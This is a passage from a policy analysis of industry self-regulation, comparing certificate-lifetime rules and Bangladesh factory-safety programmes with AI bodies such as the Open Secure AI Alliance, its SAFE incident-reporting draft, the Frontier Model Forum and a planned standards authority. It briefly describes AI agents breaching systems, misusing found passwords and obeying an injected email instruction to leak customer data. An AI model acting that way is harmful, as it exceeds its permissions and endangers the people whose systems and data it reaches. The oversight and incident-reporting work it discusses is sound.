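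In 2025 Apple proposed a much shorter limit on certificate lifetimes and took it to a vote. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lowers the maximum from 398 days to 200, then 100, and finally 47 between March 2026 and March 2029. It will also eventually require issuers to recheck who controls a web address every 10 days. Apple's drafter, Wilson (2024), explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that the final limit was 47 days rather than 45 so that issuers could sell 45-day certificates without reaching the limit. The first step is now in force. Since March 2026 the issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates, according to its notice *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

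A website will need about eight certificates a year under the final limit, which is practical only with automatic renewal. Yet no issuer voted against the limit. The spread of automation since 2019 and the long notice period could each explain this. Issuers had also learned that Apple could act without them, so a vote against the schedule might only have lost them their say in its timing. The voting record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

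The limit on certificate lifetimes is unusually easy to enforce because browsers can read the lifetime in each certificate and anyone can search public logs for violations. When GoDaddy issued certificates that exceeded the new limit in 2020, an outsider could point to examples, and GoDaddy had to treat the matter as a public compliance failure (Sleevi, *GoDaddy*). Responsible Care, by contrast, let chemical companies assess themselves. No one can tell from a finished AI model whether its developer tested it properly.

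In this case the strongest firms also wanted the stricter rule. In AI safety, the strongest firms are the ones whose conduct a consortium hopes to change, so they are in the issuers' position. A gatekeeper for frontier developers would have to be a company they depend on, such as a supplier of chips or cloud computing. Some of those suppliers develop frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do, so they may not want to act as gatekeepers.

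### Factory safety in Bangladesh, 2013 to 2023

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. Most of the big European brands joined, and so did a few American companies, such as PVH, which owns Calvin Klein.

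Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability it might face in American courts, and Walmart objected to how the Accord was governed and how it settled disputes. In July they and other North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Columbia Business School notes that Target was also a member.

Both programmes were to run for five years, and each hired engineers to check buildings for structural, fire and electrical hazards. Later in 2013 the two groups and the Bangladeshi authorities agreed on common minimum inspection standards. The technical rules were therefore largely the same, and the programmes differed mainly in who could enforce them.

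| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | 29, North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | Several hundred |
| Role of unions | Signed the agreement and held half the seats on its governing committee | Did not sign |
| Legal force | Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration | Companies made commitments to one another, which unions could not enforce |
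| Repairs completed | About 85% by mid-2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |
| What followed | A renewed agreement, a national safety council from 2020 and an international Accord from 2021 | Closed at the end of 2018, with a smaller voluntary monitoring body as successor |

Unions used the Accord's legal powers to bring two brands to arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had failed to make suppliers carry out repairs on time or to help make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. The unions had no comparable way to challenge Walmart.

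The repair figures don't show that the Alliance did better. Each group reported its own progress, and the Alliance's figure is from several months later and counts only factories that were still active suppliers. If a factory refused to make repairs and was dropped as a supplier, the Alliance's percentage would rise even though the building was no safer.

Some factories supplied members of both the Accord and the Alliance. In 2016 several labour organisations complained that the Alliance described factories as on track when the Accord's records showed overdue work on fire exits and structural safety. These organisations had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but they were comparing reports on the same buildings.

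After 2018, the Accord's signatories renewed it, handed the inspections in Bangladesh to a council of brands, manufacturers and unions, and extended the system to Pakistan in 2023. The handover gave factory owners a share of control and followed a long court case in Bangladesh, so even a binding agreement depended on the local authorities' consent.

### A randomised trial inside the Alliance

The best evidence on the Alliance's work concerns the enforcement of rules on safety committees, a narrower task than repairing buildings. A 2013 Bangladeshi law required factories to have committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards* describes a five-year arrangement in which foreign buyers took on part of the enforcement of such rules.

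For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with the Alliance to measure the effect of the enforcement programme at 84 supplier factories. The programme consisted of a little training for committee members and six months of close monitoring. Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories to go through it first, and the other 43 served as the comparison group until their turn came. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that complicated the studies of Responsible Care.

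In a 2020 working paper, Boudreau found that factories in the programme complied better with the law and improved on measures of physical safety and workers' awareness of hazards, without a significant loss of efficiency. Only factories that were already well managed improved, and workers in badly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs. This is discouraging because workers in badly managed factories presumably need protection most.

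Managers who know what inspectors want to hear may learn to tailor their answers. Boudreau (2024) notes in *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* that false answers distort the comparison only if the programme itself makes people more or less truthful. Close monitoring might have that effect, so the physical measures are more persuasive than people's answers.

The trial shows that large buyers can get suppliers to follow a safety rule that the government had not enforced. All 84 factories supplied Alliance members, so the trial can't compare the Alliance with the Accord or show whether legally binding promises work better than voluntary ones. It also did not test whether the Alliance's building repairs made a collapse less likely, and it can't show how long the committees stayed active after the monitors left.

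For AI, the buyers in this experiment correspond to large customers and the factories to developers. The comparison overstates the customers' leverage, because a garment factory that loses Walmart may close, while a frontier developer can usually find other customers.

### Did the rival body weaken protection or widen it?

The case for the Alliance is that its members would otherwise have done less. Walmart had rejected binding arbitration from the start, and a weaker programme with real inspections was better for workers than each company's promise to oversee its own suppliers. The Alliance used much the same technical standards as the Accord and could bar a factory from supplying any of its members. Boudreau's results also suggest that the programme was more than public relations.

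Critics reply that the Alliance gave American companies a respectable way to avoid the Accord. After Rana Plaza they were under intense public pressure, and PVH's signature showed that American law did not rule out joining. Without the Alliance as an alternative, Gap in particular might have accepted a compromise on liability. The Alliance also gave workers no right to take its members to arbitration, and it closed while the Accord continued.

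The disagreement depends largely on how likely the American companies were to join the Accord without the Alliance. Suppose the Accord would have cut the danger in their factories by 80% and the Alliance cut it by 60%. Then the Alliance was better for the workers there unless the companies would otherwise have had more than a 75% chance (60/80) of joining the Accord. If the Accord's protection would have lasted ten years and the Alliance's only five, the threshold falls to about 38%.

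These percentages are invented, and nobody can observe what Walmart would have done. A chance above 75% seems too high given Walmart's objections, so the Alliance probably widened protection during its first five years. The longer record is less favourable because a chance above 38% is much more plausible, at least for Gap.

In Bangladesh, a factory that sold to brands in both programmes had to meet the stricter standard, much as certificate issuers had to satisfy the strictest browser. Any repair that an Accord brand demanded therefore also protected the people sewing clothes for Walmart in the same building. If frontier developers set up a more lenient safety body of their own, they would face similar pressure only if some of their customers or suppliers insisted on the stricter standard.

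## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its missing members

Many members of the Open Secure AI Alliance buy frontier developers' models or supply the chips and cloud computing those developers need. Clothing brands had a similar link to factories in Bangladesh, and could demand repairs because they bought the factories' shirts. So far, the alliance has set no conditions for doing business with a developer. It has published software tools and one draft standard, for reporting incidents involving AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own).

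### From launch to December 2026

NVIDIA launched the alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding members, including the foundation itself, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects.

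On August 4 several members published the draft reporting standard. On September 2 the Linux Foundation announced that it was taking over the alliance's governance, as THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reported. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a press release on September 14. In December the alliance's website still asked for comments on the draft, and the alliance had not announced a finished standard.

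### Which developers joined

Reports of the membership differ, partly because NVIDIA kept adding names to its launch announcement. NVIDIA now lists about 120 organisations, all as "inaugural partners". They include Amazon, although it joined on August 4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. They also include Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, although *Canonical joins the Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sneddon, 2026) reported the move only in September.

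On July 24, three days before the alliance launched, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged the US government in an open letter not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

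| Company | Founding member on July 27 | On NVIDIA's expanded list | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Signed the open-weights letter |
| Anthropic | No | No | Declined to sign the letter |
| Google | No | No | Signed the letter; Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is a member |
| Meta | No | No | Signed the letter |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Joined on August 4 and contributed tools for building and restricting agents |
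| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed the letter and contributed testing tools |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division) | Yes | Yes | Published the code of its coding agent, Grok Build |

Anthropic's refusal therefore applies to the letter. Google, OpenAI and Meta supported the letter but did not join the alliance, so a company's public position on open weights is a poor predictor of whether it joined.

It isn't clear whether any of the four absent companies turned down an invitation. Callahan writes in *Nvidia’s Open Secure AI Alliance Has 37 Members* that all four "declined to join". Daily News' anonymous digest *OpenAI Declines to Join Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI Alliance* attributes the decision to OpenAI's management but names no source. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reported at the launch that it was unclear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI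 were absent. None of the four appears to have explained its absence since, and NVIDIA has not said publicly whom it invited.

Parekh suggested in *AI* that timing alone might explain Meta's absence, because companies often join such groups late. Amazon joined eight days after the launch, but Meta is still not on NVIDIA's expanded list.

Some alliance members, including Mistral and SpaceXAI, train large models. Both failed the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index (SpaceXAI under its earlier name, xAI), while the four missing companies took the top four places. The grades date from the month the alliance began, so they can't show whether membership helps.

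### How the Shared AI Findings Exchange would work

The draft standard is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Companies often investigate incidents internally, and nobody else learns from them. The existing channels for reporting software flaws are poorly suited to these incidents. A flaw normally gets an identifier and then a patch, but an agent that finds a password and misuses it may have revealed nothing that anyone can patch. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, making this point.

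Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. These include an AI system entering another organisation's systems without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would have to report such events even if the target was mistaken for a simulation. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended participants.

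Suppose a travel company's AI agent finds a stored password and uses it to enter an airline's booking system. The travel company would have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of its actions. It would then face these deadlines, compiled from reports by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the travel company would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the airline |
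| 72 hours | Notify customers, if there is a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The first report is confidential, but the public could learn of the incident within a month. A company would have considerable discretion to delay or limit its public report for security, legal or investigative reasons.

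SAFE would then look for failures that recur across incidents. For example, if several companies' agents found passwords in the same kind of log file, SAFE could publish a rule for detecting such passwords and a test for other companies to run on their agents. Its reviews would cover the whole system, from the model and its safeguards to the people who supervised it. The Linux Foundation also expects SAFE to publish recommended configurations and advice on responding to incidents.

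The draft calls for independent governance by representatives from across the industry, with no single company or type of company in control of the findings. Government agencies could take part as observers.

Companies would get no special legal protection for what they report to SAFE. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the scheme follows NASA's reporting system for aviation, and compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. His comparison treats two separate parts of aviation safety as one. NASA collects confidential accounts from pilots and others and removes their names, while accident investigators read the flight recorders. SAFE would ask companies both to describe the incident and to keep the recording.

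TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that a lawyer suing a company could demand the same logs and use them against it, because the draft says "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A cautious company might therefore report as little as it could. Another NVIDIA executive, Julien Soriano, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but Axios published that remark just a week after the draft came out, before any company had needed to file a damaging report.

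The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn, without a focus on blame or enforcement. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was similarly lenient and had no measurable benefit. SAFE may have a better chance of attracting honest participation, because its members would learn from one another's reports. But a member could read those reports while filing few of its own.

SAFE is still a draft, so no frontier developer has adopted it as a finished standard or reported an incident through a working exchange. Anyone can comment on the draft on GitHub. News coverage doesn't mention any comments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, but this is weak evidence that they haven't commented, since journalists seldom report on such comments. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose incidents on July 21 and July 31, according to SiliconANGLE, but they decided for themselves what to publish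 and when.

### Security around a model and events inside a lab

The alliance can do much of its work without help from the company that trained the model. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out the actions it requests. A business can control the harness even if it can't look inside the model.

When an agent that handles invoices asks for access, an identity system called SPIFFE, to which the computer company HPE contributes, lets other programs verify which agent it is. Amazon's Cedar checks each request against fixed rules, which might allow the agent to read invoices but not pay them. NVIDIA's OpenShell isolates the agent by limiting what it can see and do. Uber's ADR, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, reconstructs the steps from a user's instruction to the agent's actions. If the agent crashes, software from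 LangChain can restart it from a saved point.

None of this depends on whether the model is open or closed. A bank that distrusts every AI developer could still use these tools to limit the damage an agent can do. The tools are less useful when the developer runs the whole agent on its own servers, because the customer may see only some of the agent's steps.

The tools are also poor evidence that the alliance has had an effect. Cedar and several others are older than the alliance, and their makers might have kept improving them without it. Better evidence would be a tool that two members built because the alliance brought them together, or a product that a frontier developer changed after reading SAFE's advice.

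The alliance has much less access and influence inside a frontier developer. Its members can't decide what goes into a closed model's training or see which tests the developer ran or skipped before release. They can test the finished product from outside, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates some of that work. They can do more with an open-weight model. Cognition, which makes coding agents, released a test of models built on open ones. According to NVIDIA, the test shows that further training can reduce the risks.

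SAFE's largest gap would be incidents that never leave a lab. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's systems, that company can report what it saw, but probably only the developer knows about failed attempts. Suppose one developer's internal tests produce 40 break-in attempts in a year and 2 reach another company. Without the developer's help, SAFE would hear about at most 2.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because, unlike breaches, they usually don't make the news. SAFE could still collect many of them from businesses that use agents. But most businesses get a model only after its release, while the model's developer sees failures earlier, when a warning could still change the product.

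### The dispute over openness and control

The alliance argues that defenders need AI tools they can inspect, change and run on their own computers. Its main example is Hugging Face's response to the July breach. According to NVIDIA, closed AI tools could not distinguish attackers from defenders and blocked essential parts of the investigation. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Red Hat, which helped draft SAFE, also cites the case as evidence for open weights.

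The case shows that a defender needs a model that will do the work, which is a narrower point than the alliance makes. The developer of a closed model could meet that need by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. But Hugging Face would then have had to trust the developer not to withdraw access, and might have had to send it confidential data during an attack. Running an open model avoided both problems, so the alliance has a reasonable argument. But it has not shown that an American alliance was necessary, since GLM 5.2 came from Z.ai, a company in Beijing, as Tom's Hardware reported.

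Openness also makes some risks worse. The Linux Foundation concedes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Gene Moody, of the software company Action1, told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone who runs a model locally can modify or remove its safety controls. The alliance replies that attackers can misuse closed systems too, and that openness should come with strong safeguards and testing. This doesn't fully answer Moody, because an attacker has no reason to install the safeguards.

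Other critics care more about who is missing. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He also said the industry needs liability rules for when an agent goes beyond its task. Cybersecurity Dive questioned how widely companies would adopt SAFE without OpenAI and Anthropic.

The alliance's best reply is that SAFE would treat open and closed systems alike, and that other companies can supply part of the missing information. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's, so both may see incidents that affect their customers, but neither can report everything that happens in the developers' own tests. Frontier developers can also cooperate elsewhere, such as in the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own information-sharing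 agreement, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The alliance's governance was a weakness from the start. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA called the group "a movement" and set out no charter, board or voting rules. A competitor could reasonably have worried about giving its engineers' time, or details of its security failures, to a group that NVIDIA led. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, was suspicious of new AI security initiatives more generally, and told Infosecurity Magazine that many of them are trying to set industry standards before governments step in.

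The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to take part, although it formalised a hosting role the Foundation already had (Virtualization Review, 2026). The Foundation can treat rival companies evenly, but it is not neutral about open models. It signed the July letter and wants policymakers to encourage them. A developer that opposes releasing the weights of powerful models would be joining a body whose host has publicly taken the opposite position.

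The move did not settle members' obligations to one another. The alliance invites members on its website to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape advice for policymakers, but it lists no minimum requirement. The move also did not bring in the missing developers, as The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined at the time. NVIDIA sells chips that frontier developers need, and could in theory have made reporting to SAFE a condition of sale. The Linux Foundation mostly hosts software that anyone can use for free, so it has far less to withhold.

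## Standards bodies that frontier developers run or join

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, but they belong to other groups with some of the same members. All three helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, alongside NVIDIA. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation at the Linux Foundation, and Google joined from the start. So neither NVIDIA's presence nor the Linux Foundation's role is enough to explain why the three companies stayed out of the alliance.

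The dates in the table show when each list of companies was current.

| Body | Large AI developers involved | Subject | Who can take part | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (May 2026) | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | Companies that develop such models | All six signed an information-sharing agreement, but sharing is voluntary |
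| Coalition for Secure AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (founding list, July 2024) | Security of AI systems | Companies pay to sponsor it, and anyone can contribute technical work | None; it publishes guidance and tools |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (founding list, December 2025) | Software and protocols for AI agents | Companies pay to join, and anyone can propose changes to the code | None, but a product that ignores a protocol may not connect to others |
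| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (September 2026) | Testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Enforcement powers not announced |

Each body in the table had at least two of the three frontier developers among its founders, so they could shape its rules from the beginning. If they joined the alliance, they would enter a group whose position on open models others had already set. The working bodies also don't require members to publicise their own failures, but SAFE, the alliance's draft scheme for reporting incidents, would often expect a public account within 30 days.

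Four bodies are too few to tell which of these differences matters more. Duplication could also be part of the explanation, since the Coalition for Secure AI, hosted by the standards consortium OASIS, already covers much of the alliance's subject. One of its projects, for example, concerns digital signatures that let a customer check whether anyone has altered a model since its release. A company that already sends engineers there might see little point in joining a second group.

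Rivalry doesn't seem to be the obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more closely with one another than with most of the alliance's members, yet they keep founding organizations together. This fits Baron and Pohlmann's finding that rivals often share a consortium once they want a common standard. It fits less well with Axelrod's model of the UNIX alliances.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

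Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. Members can report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They can warn one another about attempts to steal or manipulate models. They can also share evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

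The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for certain safety and security purposes, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. For example, if OpenAI found a jailbreak that works on questions about pathogens, Anthropic could test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but couldn't use the material to improve its products in other ways. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect members' trade secrets and to keep the exchange within antitrust law.

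The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures in either document for how many reports members filed or how many flaws they fixed as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or most contributions come from one. This evidence is better than a membership list because it describes something the members did together, but it is still their own account.

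The small membership may be part of why the agreement works at all, since each member is large enough to have something to trade.

In February the Forum planned a pilot with companies outside the group, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this expansion and described the sharing so far as a pilot among its six members. Even if the plan succeeds, a hospital or bank that uses AI agents would remain outside. The Forum also wants to exchange information with governments and share some of its safety tools more widely.

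### Could the Forum's agreement and SAFE connect?

The Forum's agreement and SAFE both aim to let companies learn from one another's problems, but they differ on almost every practical point.

| | Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six large AI developers | Developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers, researchers and others |
| What they share | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities, whether or not anything has gone wrong | Incidents and some near misses involving AI agents |
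| Timing | Whenever a member chooses | First report within four business days |
| Who finds out | Other participants, in confidence | SAFE first, then often the public after 30 days |
| Result | Changes to members' own models and safeguards, plus some guidance | Tests, detection rules and advice for a wider group of companies |
| Status | In use since 2025 | Draft, with no reports filed |

The two schemes mostly do different jobs. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a bank's AI agent obeys it and leaks customer data. The bank could tell SAFE what the agent did and which permissions it had. The model's developer could tell the other Forum members which wording got past its safeguards. Neither group's members would have much use for the other's full report, but they would benefit from a summary. SAFE could tell the Forum which kinds of attack were spreading, and the Forum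 could give SAFE a test that didn't reveal how to carry out the attack.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups and could arrange such an exchange. They probably couldn't just pass material across, because the Forum's agreement restricts how it can be used and SAFE is meant to publish much of what it learns. Someone would have to negotiate rules for removing sensitive details.

The Forum's advice gives SAFE mixed support. In its May brief, written before the alliance existed, the Forum recommended voluntary channels for reporting near misses, which are part of what SAFE would provide. But it warned that companies will share less if participating exposes them to regulators, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Both warnings apply to SAFE, although its first report would be confidential and could be preliminary. The Forum says it wants its sharing to work alongside other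 schemes, so there is no obvious objection in principle to linking it with SAFE.

Competition is more likely to be over developers' effort. A developer that has already told five rivals about a problem may feel it has done its part and never tell SAFE.

### How the Model Context Protocol became a shared standard

The developers have cooperated much more readily on compatibility. A language model can't check a calendar or look up a customer's order unless someone connects it to the relevant software. If 5 AI applications each need a separate connector for each of 20 services, programmers have to write 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, they need to write only 25 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service.

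Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, with a public specification and free code. To use it, a calendar company runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the available actions, such as adding a meeting. The AI application passes this list to the model. If the model selects an action, the application sends the request to the server and gives the model the result.

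OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would support MCP, and Google followed in April. Microsoft added it to Copilot products that spring. Anthropic still controlled the protocol, so its rivals were adopting a standard that no consortium had approved. MCP was an unusual de facto standard because OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic.

OpenAI adopted MCP, although Katz and Shapiro's model would lead us to expect the firm with the most users to resist. The network that mattered here was the services that people had already connected through MCP. Adopting it gave OpenAI access to all of them without having to persuade anyone to write new software. OpenAI also had little to defend, because it had closed its earlier ChatGPT plugin system in 2024.

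In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP, which by then had more than 10,000 active public servers, to the new Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose. Anthropic's main rivals had adopted MCP months earlier, so the foundation can't have caused the protocol's success. It did give those rivals some assurance that Anthropic wouldn't change the terms later. AT&T's competitors opposed it in the UNIX dispute because they feared that kind of change. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions, so Anthropic's engineers did not immediately lose their influence.

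The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) security features lagged behind its adoption. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was allowed to connect, and the maintainers added one in March 2025. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any action before the model carries it out, but an application that doesn't offer this choice still connects to every server. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to follow the part of MCP that makes products work together, but not the part that protects users.

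### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would deal with safety directly. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The industry runs FINRA, which sets rules for its members and disciplines them under the supervision of a government agency.

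Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the oversight body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests revealed a major risk. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computers. He hoped the body would start work before the end of the year.

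Hassabis's plan quickly gained support from other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a stronger approach, in which a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

For a while, the government seemed likely to take part. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal three days after Hassabis published his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the one under review. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

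Accounts differ slightly on the reason for the delay. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft lacked support inside the administration. 李, in a Chinese account of the same reporting titled *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

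The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight.

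According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources.

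Under the plan for incident reports, the Authority and SAFE could each write rules for the same events. A company might then have to report one agent's break-in twice, in different formats and by different deadlines. That would give the developers a respectable reason to ignore SAFE, much as the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety gave Walmart an alternative to the Accord. A common reporting form would prevent most of the duplication, and it would be easier to agree on one now, while SAFE is a draft and the Authority has no rules.

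The Authority, which is meant to certify auditors, does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. Under the White House's joint commitment, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will probably have to choose those auditors before the Authority can certify any, and it could later end up approving whatever arrangements its founders had already made.

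### Who would be outside, and why they object

Meta and NVIDIA are among the six companies that agreed to hire auditors, so they accept some outside checking, but their leaders object to a larger role for government or their competitors.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. Zuckerberg's most relevant public statement is a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argues that openly released models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let many people find and fix flaws. On that view, industry-wide coordination is itself a risk, because three companies that keep their best models closed would decide what counts as dangerous in everyone else's, and the whole industry would repeat their mistakes.

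Meta also has a commercial interest in that argument, because it competes with all three founders. But the founders have a commercial interest in their arguments for the Authority too.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he agrees AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute is "over who writes them". Cohere was a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI along with those developers, so it evidently doesn't object to every group they join.

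A rule could shut out open models without mentioning them. If the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but a company that had released its model's weights could not. Supporters of open models would call that rule biased. Its defenders could reply that being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a hazard that a safety body shouldn't ignore for the sake of fairness.

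A better rule would probably depend on what a model can do. The Authority could ask, for instance, whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen after someone has removed its safeguards. A weak open model would pass, but a very capable one might not. This rule would still be stricter on open models, because open models' safeguards are easier to remove than closed models', but the difference would reflect the risk.

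Supporters mainly respond to the fear of exclusion by saying that few models would be affected. Axios found that Hassabis, Amodei and other AI leaders wanted to target models capable of catastrophic harm, and that none wanted a broad crackdown. The Authority's planners don't expect to assess Meta or most open-model developers in the first round, though they could once a model reached a certain capability level.

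This only partly answers Gomez. A company exempt in the first round may have no seat when the founders write the tests, and could become subject to them a year later. The planners hadn't settled the membership rules by September. They could meet much of the objection by giving open-model developers a vote before setting the thresholds.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the idea that AI might destroy humanity "is not grounded on science" and called such predictions irresponsible. If he is right, a body that can coordinate slowdowns is unnecessary. But NVIDIA would lose sales if developers bought fewer chips during a slowdown, so Huang has a financial interest in the question.

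Other critics think the Authority would be too weak. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has criticised letting AI companies police themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who would choose the watchdogs. Under the current plan, developers would pay for the body that certifies the auditors who inspect them. Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that strong firms will choose a friendly certifier if they can, and here they could create one. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

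The founders can fairly answer that they first wanted federal oversight, and Amodei wanted a regulator with more power than the Authority would have. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that frontier AI needed national and international standards. For the founders, self-regulation could be a temporary measure while governments decide what to do. It could also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass one of the three bills that would let the government block dangerous models (described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

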